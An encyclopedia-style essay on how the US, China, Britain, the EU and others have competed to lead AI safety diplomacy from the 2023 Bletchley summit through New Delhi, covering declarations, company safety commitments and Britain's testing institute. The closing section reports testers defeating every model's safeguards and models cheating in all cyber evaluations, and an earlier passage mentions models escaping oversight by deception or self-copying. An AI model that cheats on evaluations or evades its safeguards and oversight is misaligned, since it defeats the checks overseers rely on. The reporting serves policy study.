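# Great-power competition over leadership in AI safety diplomacy since the Bletchley Park summit

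## The Bletchley Park summit and what governments began to compete for

AI safety diplomacy is negotiation between governments over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Its best-known forum is a series of summits that Britain began on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, north of London. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met company heads and researchers there and endorsed a legally non-binding declaration. Governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

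Governments have also competed to lead AI safety diplomacy. The great powers in AI are the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The EU has a large market and writes rules for it. Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Finland and Singapore have diplomatic or technical influence but do not lead in the technology. Three years after Bletchley, there are still no binding global rules for frontier AI, and several of the disagreements blocking them were already visible at that first summit.

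### The risks, and why they cross borders

Britain kept the agenda narrow. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* singled out two kinds of danger from frontier AI. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a model to do harm, for example to mount a biological attack or break into critical computer systems. The second is loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions and people cannot correct it.

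A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who called it, told the public not to lose sleep over the second danger and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He argued for acting because the harm, if it came, would be very great.

States see these risks as international for fairly practical reasons. A virus or a piece of malicious software can spread beyond the country where someone made it. A company can sell access to a model worldwide from one office, and once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can recall the copies. Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope* reports that open release came up repeatedly in the closed sessions at Bletchley. Most governments therefore have to live with models that foreign companies built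 and that only foreigners, if anyone, have checked. Sunak said that developers were under pressure to build the best models fastest, and states feel a similar pressure, because a country that slows its own companies puts them at a disadvantage while other countries share the gain in safety.

### Why Britain called the summit and why it invited China

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* of 12 June 2023, Sunak (2023) made his case for hosting a summit and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Britain had £100 million for an expert taskforce and a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic of early or priority access to their models for safety research. In October he argued that only the developers had so far tested their own products, and that only governments could properly judge the risks to national security. His motive was partly commercial,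 and he said openly that a lead in safe AI would bring jobs and investment.

Britain could hardly lead through the scale of its AI investment. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) cited Stanford University figures putting that investment at $4.4 billion the previous year, less than a third of China's and under a tenth of America's. Sunak had sought President Joe Biden's backing for the summit during a visit to Washington that June. He hoped to make Britain the home of global AI regulation, but he declined to write any himself, arguing that nobody could draft sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament.

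The invitation to China caused trouble in Sunak's own party. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed it in September 2023, a week after news broke that police had arrested a Conservative parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the man denied. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* reported. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She wanted Britain to work with its allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quoted her letter as saying that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed.

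Truss's objection would be strong against a treaty, because a state that cheats on a treaty gains over the states that comply. A treaty would need verification, meaning ways to check whether a state or company has kept its promises without relying on its word. The objection had less force against the Bletchley summit, because Britain was asking governments for little more than a shared description of the risks, which gave them little to cheat on.

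### What the governments agreed and what they left out

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) accepted that frontier models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by intent or by accident. Its signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation. They placed a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of the most powerful systems. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country that fit those risks, with more transparency from companies and more testing skill inside government. They also agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

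The signatories include the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Ukraine, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined a year later.

The Bletchley Declaration is loosely worded. It sets no capability threshold (a level of AI ability at which extra duties begin) and creates no duty to test models before release, no inspections, no penalties and no new institution. The signatories only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total, once before the word "act", and each government's approach may differ according to its national circumstances. The declaration does not mention military AI, the trade in advanced chips or open-weight release. These gaps were probably necessary to get both Washington and Beijing to sign. Still, the text gave later negotiators a useful sentence on catastrophic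 harm that both great powers had endorsed.

On the second day a smaller group met. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records its conclusions, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU together with ten companies, eight of them American, but neither China nor any Chinese company. The governments planned to have outside testers examine models before and after release for dangers to national security and society, and to share the results, where they could do so safely, with countries where companies would deploy the models. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the group "like-minded governments and AI companies". China, which had taken part in describing the risks, therefore had no part in the plans to measure them. The arrangement also favoured the United States over Britain, the host, because each government was to oversee tests of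 the models developed on its own territory, and most of those models were American.

By the end of the summit, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, had also agreed to chair an international report on the science of AI safety, which Sunak had modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. South Korea and France had agreed to host the next summits.

### Rival claims to lead

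In his October speech, six days before the summit opened, Sunak promised the world's first AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced AI models. On the summit's first day, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an American one. She told delegates that countries must cooperate but that "we will compete as nations". That afternoon Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London, away from the summit. Bloomberg reported that this location was chosen to win more press attention.

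In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) disputed Britain's agenda as well as its leading role. She accepted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks might threaten humanity, but asked whether it was not also "existential" for an elderly patient to lose a health plan to a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because facial recognition was biased. She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk. She said the administration intended its domestic policies to serve as a model for the world, and announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on military AI, a subject missing from the Bletchley text. Two days before the speech, Biden had signed an executive order under which, Harris said, developers would have to give the government their safety test results, whereas Britain had access to models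 only because companies had agreed to provide it.

Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans "definitely cut across the summit". British officials replied that the US government had told them about its institute months before and had planned the announcement to coincide with the event. Both accounts can be true, since allies may coordinate their timing and still compete for publicity.

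The EU promoted its AI Act, which was then almost finished and would bind developers of "high risk" applications. "I came here to sell our AI Act," said Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission. She warned that democracies that failed to make the rules would end up following rules made by others. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, worried that a single country, the United States, might hold all the companies, devices and skills.

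China had moved first, on 18 October, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In it, China supported talks within the UN framework on a new international institution, according to the passage quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, offered more dialogue on safety and said that all countries, whatever their size, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported. Washington was restricting the sale of advanced chips to China at the time, and Wu seems to have been responding to that policy.

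### The G7's Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes Britain and the United States but not China, produced the most detailed international text on AI that autumn. Its leaders had started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. In a statement on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders (2023) issued guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on developers to apply the code.

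The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of eleven voluntary actions. Under the code, developers should test a model at several points before and after release, using both internal and outside testers. They should check whether it could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive hacking, control physical infrastructure, copy itself or train other models, or set off a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. They should also publish what the model can and cannot safely do, share information about incidents, protect the trained parameters from theft and, where feasible, mark AI-made content. The Bletchley signatories had agreed on nothing so concrete, but the code is addressed to companies, and each jurisdiction may apply it in its own way.

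The G7 also promised some means of monitoring, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, took on that work. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that belongs to the process, gives a timeline. Twenty organisations tested a reporting form in 2024. The OECD opened the scheme in February 2025, and 17 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the first reports that April. By May 2026 only 25 had done so. Governments were more willing to declare support. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), which Japan set up for countries that support the process, counted 66 countries and regions in March 2026.

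At the end of May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version aimed partly at small firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it. They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Anthropic or Google, which had both reported in 2025. Each organisation writes its own report, so outsiders can read and compare the reports, but the scheme falls well short of verification. CAIDP itself told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not protect people's rights, and asked for enforceable law.

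### Four powers that make up leadership

"Leadership" covers at least four powers here, and a government can hold one of them without the rest.

Convening power is the ability to bring governments together and decide who else attends. Britain had it in November 2023, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* observed that this gave it considerable freedom to set an agenda that suited its national goals. The power is short-lived because it passes to the next host.

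The power to word the agreed text is harder to see from outside, but whoever holds it decides which dangers officials will spend the following years discussing. Britain got its two chosen risks into the declaration, which also included passages that suited other governments, on the digital divide and differing national circumstances.

The power to make others follow a rule usually comes from a binding obligation in a law or ratified treaty that a court, regulator or treaty body can apply. It can also come from controlling something others need, such as a market, chips or models. In 2023 the EU and the United States could both claim some of this power, but Britain had very little.

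Blocking an agreement is the form of power that takes the least diplomatic skill. A government can refuse to sign, keep its companies out of a scheme or withhold technology. The United States and China hold most of this power, since an agreement on frontier AI that left out either country would miss many of the important developers. Their power to block largely explains why the Bletchley text is so loose.

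Governments have pursued these powers in six main ways. They host summits, build expertise in testing models, pass laws that apply to foreign companies, grant or withhold chips and models, set up organisations, and talk to each other in private. Almost any well-organised state can host a summit, but very few can withhold chips.

### Summits and rival events by date

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists four summits up to February 2026. Swissinfo reported the hosts of the next two in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), and NDTV reported the Geneva dates in *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

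- May 2023: G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process in Japan.
- June 2023: Britain announces that it will host the first AI safety summit.
- 18 October 2023: Xi announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 30 October 2023: G7 leaders issue the Hiroshima code of conduct, and Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announces its own safety institute.
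- May 2024: South Korea and Britain host the AI Seoul Summit, and Japan launches the Hiroshima Friends Group.
- February 2025: France and India co-host the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the OECD opens the Hiroshima reporting scheme.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- July 2026: The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in Geneva.
- July 2026: Governments sign the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led body in Shanghai.
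- 21–22 June 2027: Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva.
- 2028: The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit after that.

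## How a summit host shapes the agenda

The summit series has no permanent secretariat, so each host makes most of the arrangements. It picks a name and theme, decides whom to invite, runs the drafting of the declaration, arranges side deals with companies and other governments, and helps choose the next host. South Korea, France and India used these choices to move the series away from the dangers of frontier AI and towards investment and access to the technology. It is less clear how far the hosts caused this shift and how far they followed changing attitudes in Washington and elsewhere.

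### The name and the theme

Britain had called its event the AI Safety Summit. Six months later South Korea, with Britain as co-chair, dropped "safety" from the title and made innovation and inclusivity equal goals. At first this did little to weaken the focus on safety. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the dangers in more detail than governments had at Bletchley Park. In their statement, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024), the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with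 the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

France called its summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit* (CSIS), "action" meant adopting AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism. His themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in its AI sector. Macron also used the summit to promote French nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the line "plug, baby, plug", a dig at President Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

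France had settled on the summit's new name by May 2024, when the leaders in Seoul used it in their declaration, and Trump did not win the election until that November. His administration, which had taken office three weeks before the summit, pushed much harder in the direction the host had already chosen. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He also said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Vance criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, offered partnership on American terms, and left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke. She too concentrated on investment, and announced €50 billion of public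 money on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

India called its summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The organisers divided the programme into seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which covered security and trust. The others dealt with matters such as skills, science, energy use and economic growth. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation as head of the White House science office, approved of the progression from safety to action to impact. But he wondered whether the new names were "much more than cosmetic", and complained that too many international forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

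Switzerland has avoided a slogan in the summit's title. Katharina Frey, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that the government had decided on an official name, and officials explained that "Geneva AI Summit" reflected inclusivity and neutrality. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, lists two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which puts safety back among the host's stated aims. The office also describes the series as dedicated to AI governance, which may cause trouble with the United States, since Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI".

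### The guest list

Britain capped attendance at Bletchley Park at about 100 people. South Korea kept the leaders' session small as well. The leaders who endorsed the Seoul Declaration came from the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The ministers' meeting on the second day included more countries, and Chinese officials attended it in person.

France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. CSIS judged that this made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investors. Researchers and campaigners discussed loss of control over AI at some of the roughly 100 side events held over ten days, well away from the main stage. CSIS's account gives the impression of two separate gatherings.

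India went much further and opened its summit to 300,000 people. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants from the American think tank Brookings, reports that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. The paper calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people took a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year on 17 February, an awkward choice of dates for a host that wanted both great powers to take part.

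The size of a summit affects what it can do. At a meeting of around 100 people, participants can debate what counts as a severe risk, and officials can share some sensitive information. A summit with thousands of attendees brings the host publicity and contracts, and lets engineers and representatives of small countries meet people they otherwise never would. But it is a poor setting for negotiating a risk threshold, which officials would have to do beforehand or in a separate meeting.

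### Drafting the declaration

South Korea and Britain offered governments three texts, so countries could join some and stay out of others. Leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement on cooperation in safety science, while ministers endorsed a longer statement that mentions thresholds. India signed only the ministers' statement, and China signed none. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future.

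The wording suggests likely reasons for China's absence. The leaders undertook to protect "democratic values" and supported the G7's Hiroshima code, which China had not helped write. The ministers' statement was less political, but its signatories accepted an increasing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries. That commitment requires little of Kenya or Chile but would have required a good deal of China, which had not joined the testing plans at Bletchley Park either.

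The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's statement, which was almost settled before delegates arrived. On 7 February, three days before the opening, EU officials circulated the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to member states for adoption at the summit, noting only a minor update to the title. A British government source quoted by the trade news site PYMNTS complained of language that Britain had been unable to amend.

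The two governments gave different reasons. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment (CSIS). Britain objected that the text was too thin. Downing Street told reporters that it did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on the harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint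 what the government disagreed with (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

Britain's explanation that the Paris statement was too thin on security and global governance looks weaker because a year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has one vague paragraph on security and nothing on global governance. Across the main summit texts, Britain has signed whenever the United States did and abstained the one time the United States abstained. A single abstention proves very little, and Britain may also have had sincere objections, but a wish to stay close to Washington would explain the whole record better than the reasons Britain gave.

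India drafted the summit declaration to attract as many endorsers as possible. On 20 February Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsers, which he hoped would pass 80. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported the remark and expected the United States not to endorse. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the declaration came out late the next day, a day later than expected, with both the United States and China among its endorsers. Britain also endorsed it.

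Counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers vary by source and date. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported 86 countries, while The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. By March the Indian government had raised the total to 91.

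### Who signed

The table shows the main government texts from the four summits. Seoul has two columns because leaders and ministers endorsed separate documents. The Paris column uses the list on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, and the New Delhi column uses the embassy's list.

| | Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paris statement, Feb 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 |
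|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| China | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All signatories | 28 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU | 27 countries, EU | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 87 countries, EU, IFAD |

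The United States and China have both signed only the first text and the last.

### Whether wider signature weakened the wording

Critics often suspect that governments use vague language to win more signatures, and the summit texts' wording on the dangers of frontier AI fits that suspicion fairly well. The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, a group of almost the same size named chemical and biological weapons and "autonomous replication". In Paris, the 60 signatories named only risks "to information integrity" and did not mention frontier AI. In New Delhi, 89 signed a text that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

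References to political values faded in a similar way. The Seoul leaders promised to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The Paris signatories, now including China, kept the reference to human rights but dropped the one to democratic values. The New Delhi text mentions neither, and uses "democratic" only in reference to spreading access to AI.

Commitments to act also became weaker, though less steadily. The ministers in Seoul planned to develop proposals on thresholds by a given date. The Paris signatories promised no work on thresholds, but they reaffirmed a commitment to set up a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. In the New Delhi document, governments mostly "take note" of initiatives, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. The word describes a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a set of security tools and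 guidance, and a network of scientific institutions, among other things.

The claim holds for severe risks, but the number of signatories is a poor explanation by itself. Seoul's ministerial statement is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, although it had only one fewer signatory. China's absence probably mattered more than the total. The Paris statement was weak on frontier AI but covered jobs, energy and market concentration more fully than its predecessors, which is partly why the United States did not sign. Its lack of detail on security gave Britain a reason to refuse, so vague wording can also lose signatures.

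The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence against the claim that involving more countries weakens a summit's warnings about risk, since the United States and China both signed it, including its warning of catastrophic harm. By 2026, the host, India, wanted a text about development, and the American government disliked talk of risk. Four summits are too few to separate the effects of these preferences from the effect of involving more countries.

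The American signature in New Delhi was still significant because Kratsios had warned governments that same week against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed their self-determination. Brookings read the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new governing bodies.

### Side deals and the Seoul company commitments

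A host can also announce agreements that not every guest has to accept. The most important so far came from Seoul, where Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves in a database of AI policy documents, has a fairly clear logic:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
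2. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from its home government where appropriate, and explains how it chose them.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model parameters from theft.
4. If it cannot do so, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit and to be open about how it was carrying out its promises. It could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

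The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Zhipu accepted thresholds at a summit where the Chinese government signed nothing. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline for publishing a framework, the UK government updated its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to 20 signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

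Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a frontier safety policy, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The twelve are nine of the eleven American signatories, Cohere of Canada, Naver, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. METR lists six companies that had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The list is undated, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise as of November 2025, including all three Chinese companies. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, therefore missed a deadline set for the summit that France hosted.

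In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. They allowed that the low scores may be natural in a young field, but found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. The Seoul text had required thresholds whose breach it "should be possible to assess".

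The Seoul commitments probably changed more than any of the governments' declarations did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, but it may have contributed to the other nine. A public promise with a deadline gave outsiders like METR something to check, and legislators have since begun to build reporting duties around such frameworks.

France's side deals concerned subjects other than safety. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, and governments agreed to set up a network of observatories on AI and jobs. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union led a coalition on AI and the environment, which UNEP described as a forum for dialogue and joint projects. Many of the companies that had signed in Seoul had published their safety frameworks by then, but CSIS observed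 that none presented them in Paris and that they used the summit to show new products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

India obtained its own company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Participating companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so officials can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Both promises would be useful, especially in a country with as many languages as India, but neither addresses severe risks or the thresholds from Seoul. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" without any effect on the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer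 scientist at Berkeley, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

India's largest gains were commercial and strategic. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, and the conglomerate Reliance alone pledged $110 billion over seven. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure the supply of semiconductors and counter China's AI efforts. China endorsed India's declaration that same week, which suggests that the declaration demanded little.

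### The next host, and what rotation does

No written rule determines which country hosts the next summit. In practice, a country volunteers and the current host and other participants agree. The first handovers were smooth, but the arrangement nearly broke down after Paris. The Paris summit's statement lists upcoming events, including the World AI Conference in China, but not a summit in India, although India was the co-host. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and focusing on work at the UN and elsewhere.

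Switzerland's bid was more orderly. In January 2026 the government confirmed that it wanted to host and had found the money, partly from third parties, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). It left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting, where President Guy Parmelin announced the Geneva summit, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported. In August the government put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its objectives, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine, then twelve, and the one before Geneva will be sixteen, while AI development has sped up.

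The Seoul thresholds are the clearest case of a commitment getting lost between hosts. France was one of the 27 governments that planned to have proposals ready for the summit in Paris. The Paris statement contains none, and its signatories merely "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier meetings. The New Delhi text does not refer to any earlier summit. Nobody had the job of asking the 27 governments what they had done about the plan, so they faced no consequences for dropping it. Tracking which companies published frameworks has likewise been left to METR and academic researchers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) correctly describes the outcomes of the first three summits as voluntary, but voluntary promises are easier to keep when somebody asks about them.

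Two other arrangements suggest what a small permanent staff could do. The G7 also rotates its presidency and has no secretariat, but the OECD maintains reporting on the G7's Hiroshima code from one presidency to the next. Bengio's International AI Safety Report came out in interim form for Seoul, in full a week before Paris and in a new edition before New Delhi, keeping the same subject while the summit themes changed. A secretariat could circulate a list of unfinished business to each new host. It could not have made the Trump administration care about thresholds or stopped governments from abandoning promises they no longer wanted to keep.

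The argument for rotating hosts is that each one brings in states that the last one did not reach, and the lists of signatories support it. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 34 had signed none of the earlier texts. The New Delhi summit added another 31, including Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, Peru, Iran and Russia. India emphasised that it was the first host from the Global South. Brookings interpreted the new agenda as a sign that many countries want to benefit from AI and fear being excluded from it. A text confined to catastrophic risk offers little to a government whose main worry is that it has no data centres. These states also matter for safety, because open-weight models spread easily and a future agreement on misuse would need far more members than the few countries that build frontier models.

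The new members joined just as the texts stopped dealing with such risks, so it is unclear whether they would support thresholds or testing if a host proposed them again. Countries can also drop out when the host changes. Nigeria signed at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and in Paris, and South Africa signed in Paris, but neither is among the 89 on the embassy's New Delhi list.

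## Testing expertise as a source of influence

A summit host controls the agenda only until the next host takes over, but it can keep a team that knows how to test frontier models. Britain built its longer-term claim to leadership on such a team. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers expected evidence on the risks to lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance".

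### How test results travel between governments

An institute first needs access to a model. Developers may provide it before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced so that testers can see what the model would do for someone who bypassed them. The testers set the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or planning a laboratory procedure, and compare its performance with that of human experts and earlier models. They report to their ministers and to the developer, and publish some of the results. They can also publish their software and instructions, so that a government with few specialists can repeat the tests instead of designing its own.

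The diplomatic influence probably comes mostly from publishing the method, because officials who adopt another country's tests are likely to adopt its view of which abilities matter and what counts as a worrying result. Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 and more of its research tools in June 2026, according to its blog. Inspect can run long conversations with a model, let it use tools and have a second model grade its answers.

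Universities and private evaluators can do much of this too, except for the national security tests that require secret government knowledge.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before release. It opened a San Francisco office to be near the developers, and now describes itself as the world's largest government team in its field.

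The British institute's budget is about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's (2026) comparison with its American counterpart. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not specify the institute's share.

The institute gets access to models through agreements with companies and governments. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff. The two bodies jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models' release, and published the results that November and December, respectively. The institute has since made separate research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

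In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, drawing on two years of tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. DIGIT reported that they needed several hours to find a general method of defeating a newer model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation, a roughly 40-fold increase.

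The institute's work on hacking has probably had the most political effect. It first estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In 2026 the institute also found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Diplomats can use this gap to estimate how long a restriction on closed models can hold before a similar ability is free to download.

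The institute has pointed out several weaknesses in these measurements. Its researchers found models cheating in all of their cyber evaluations. They also found that models solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a test with a low limit on computing power understates what a well-funded attacker could do.

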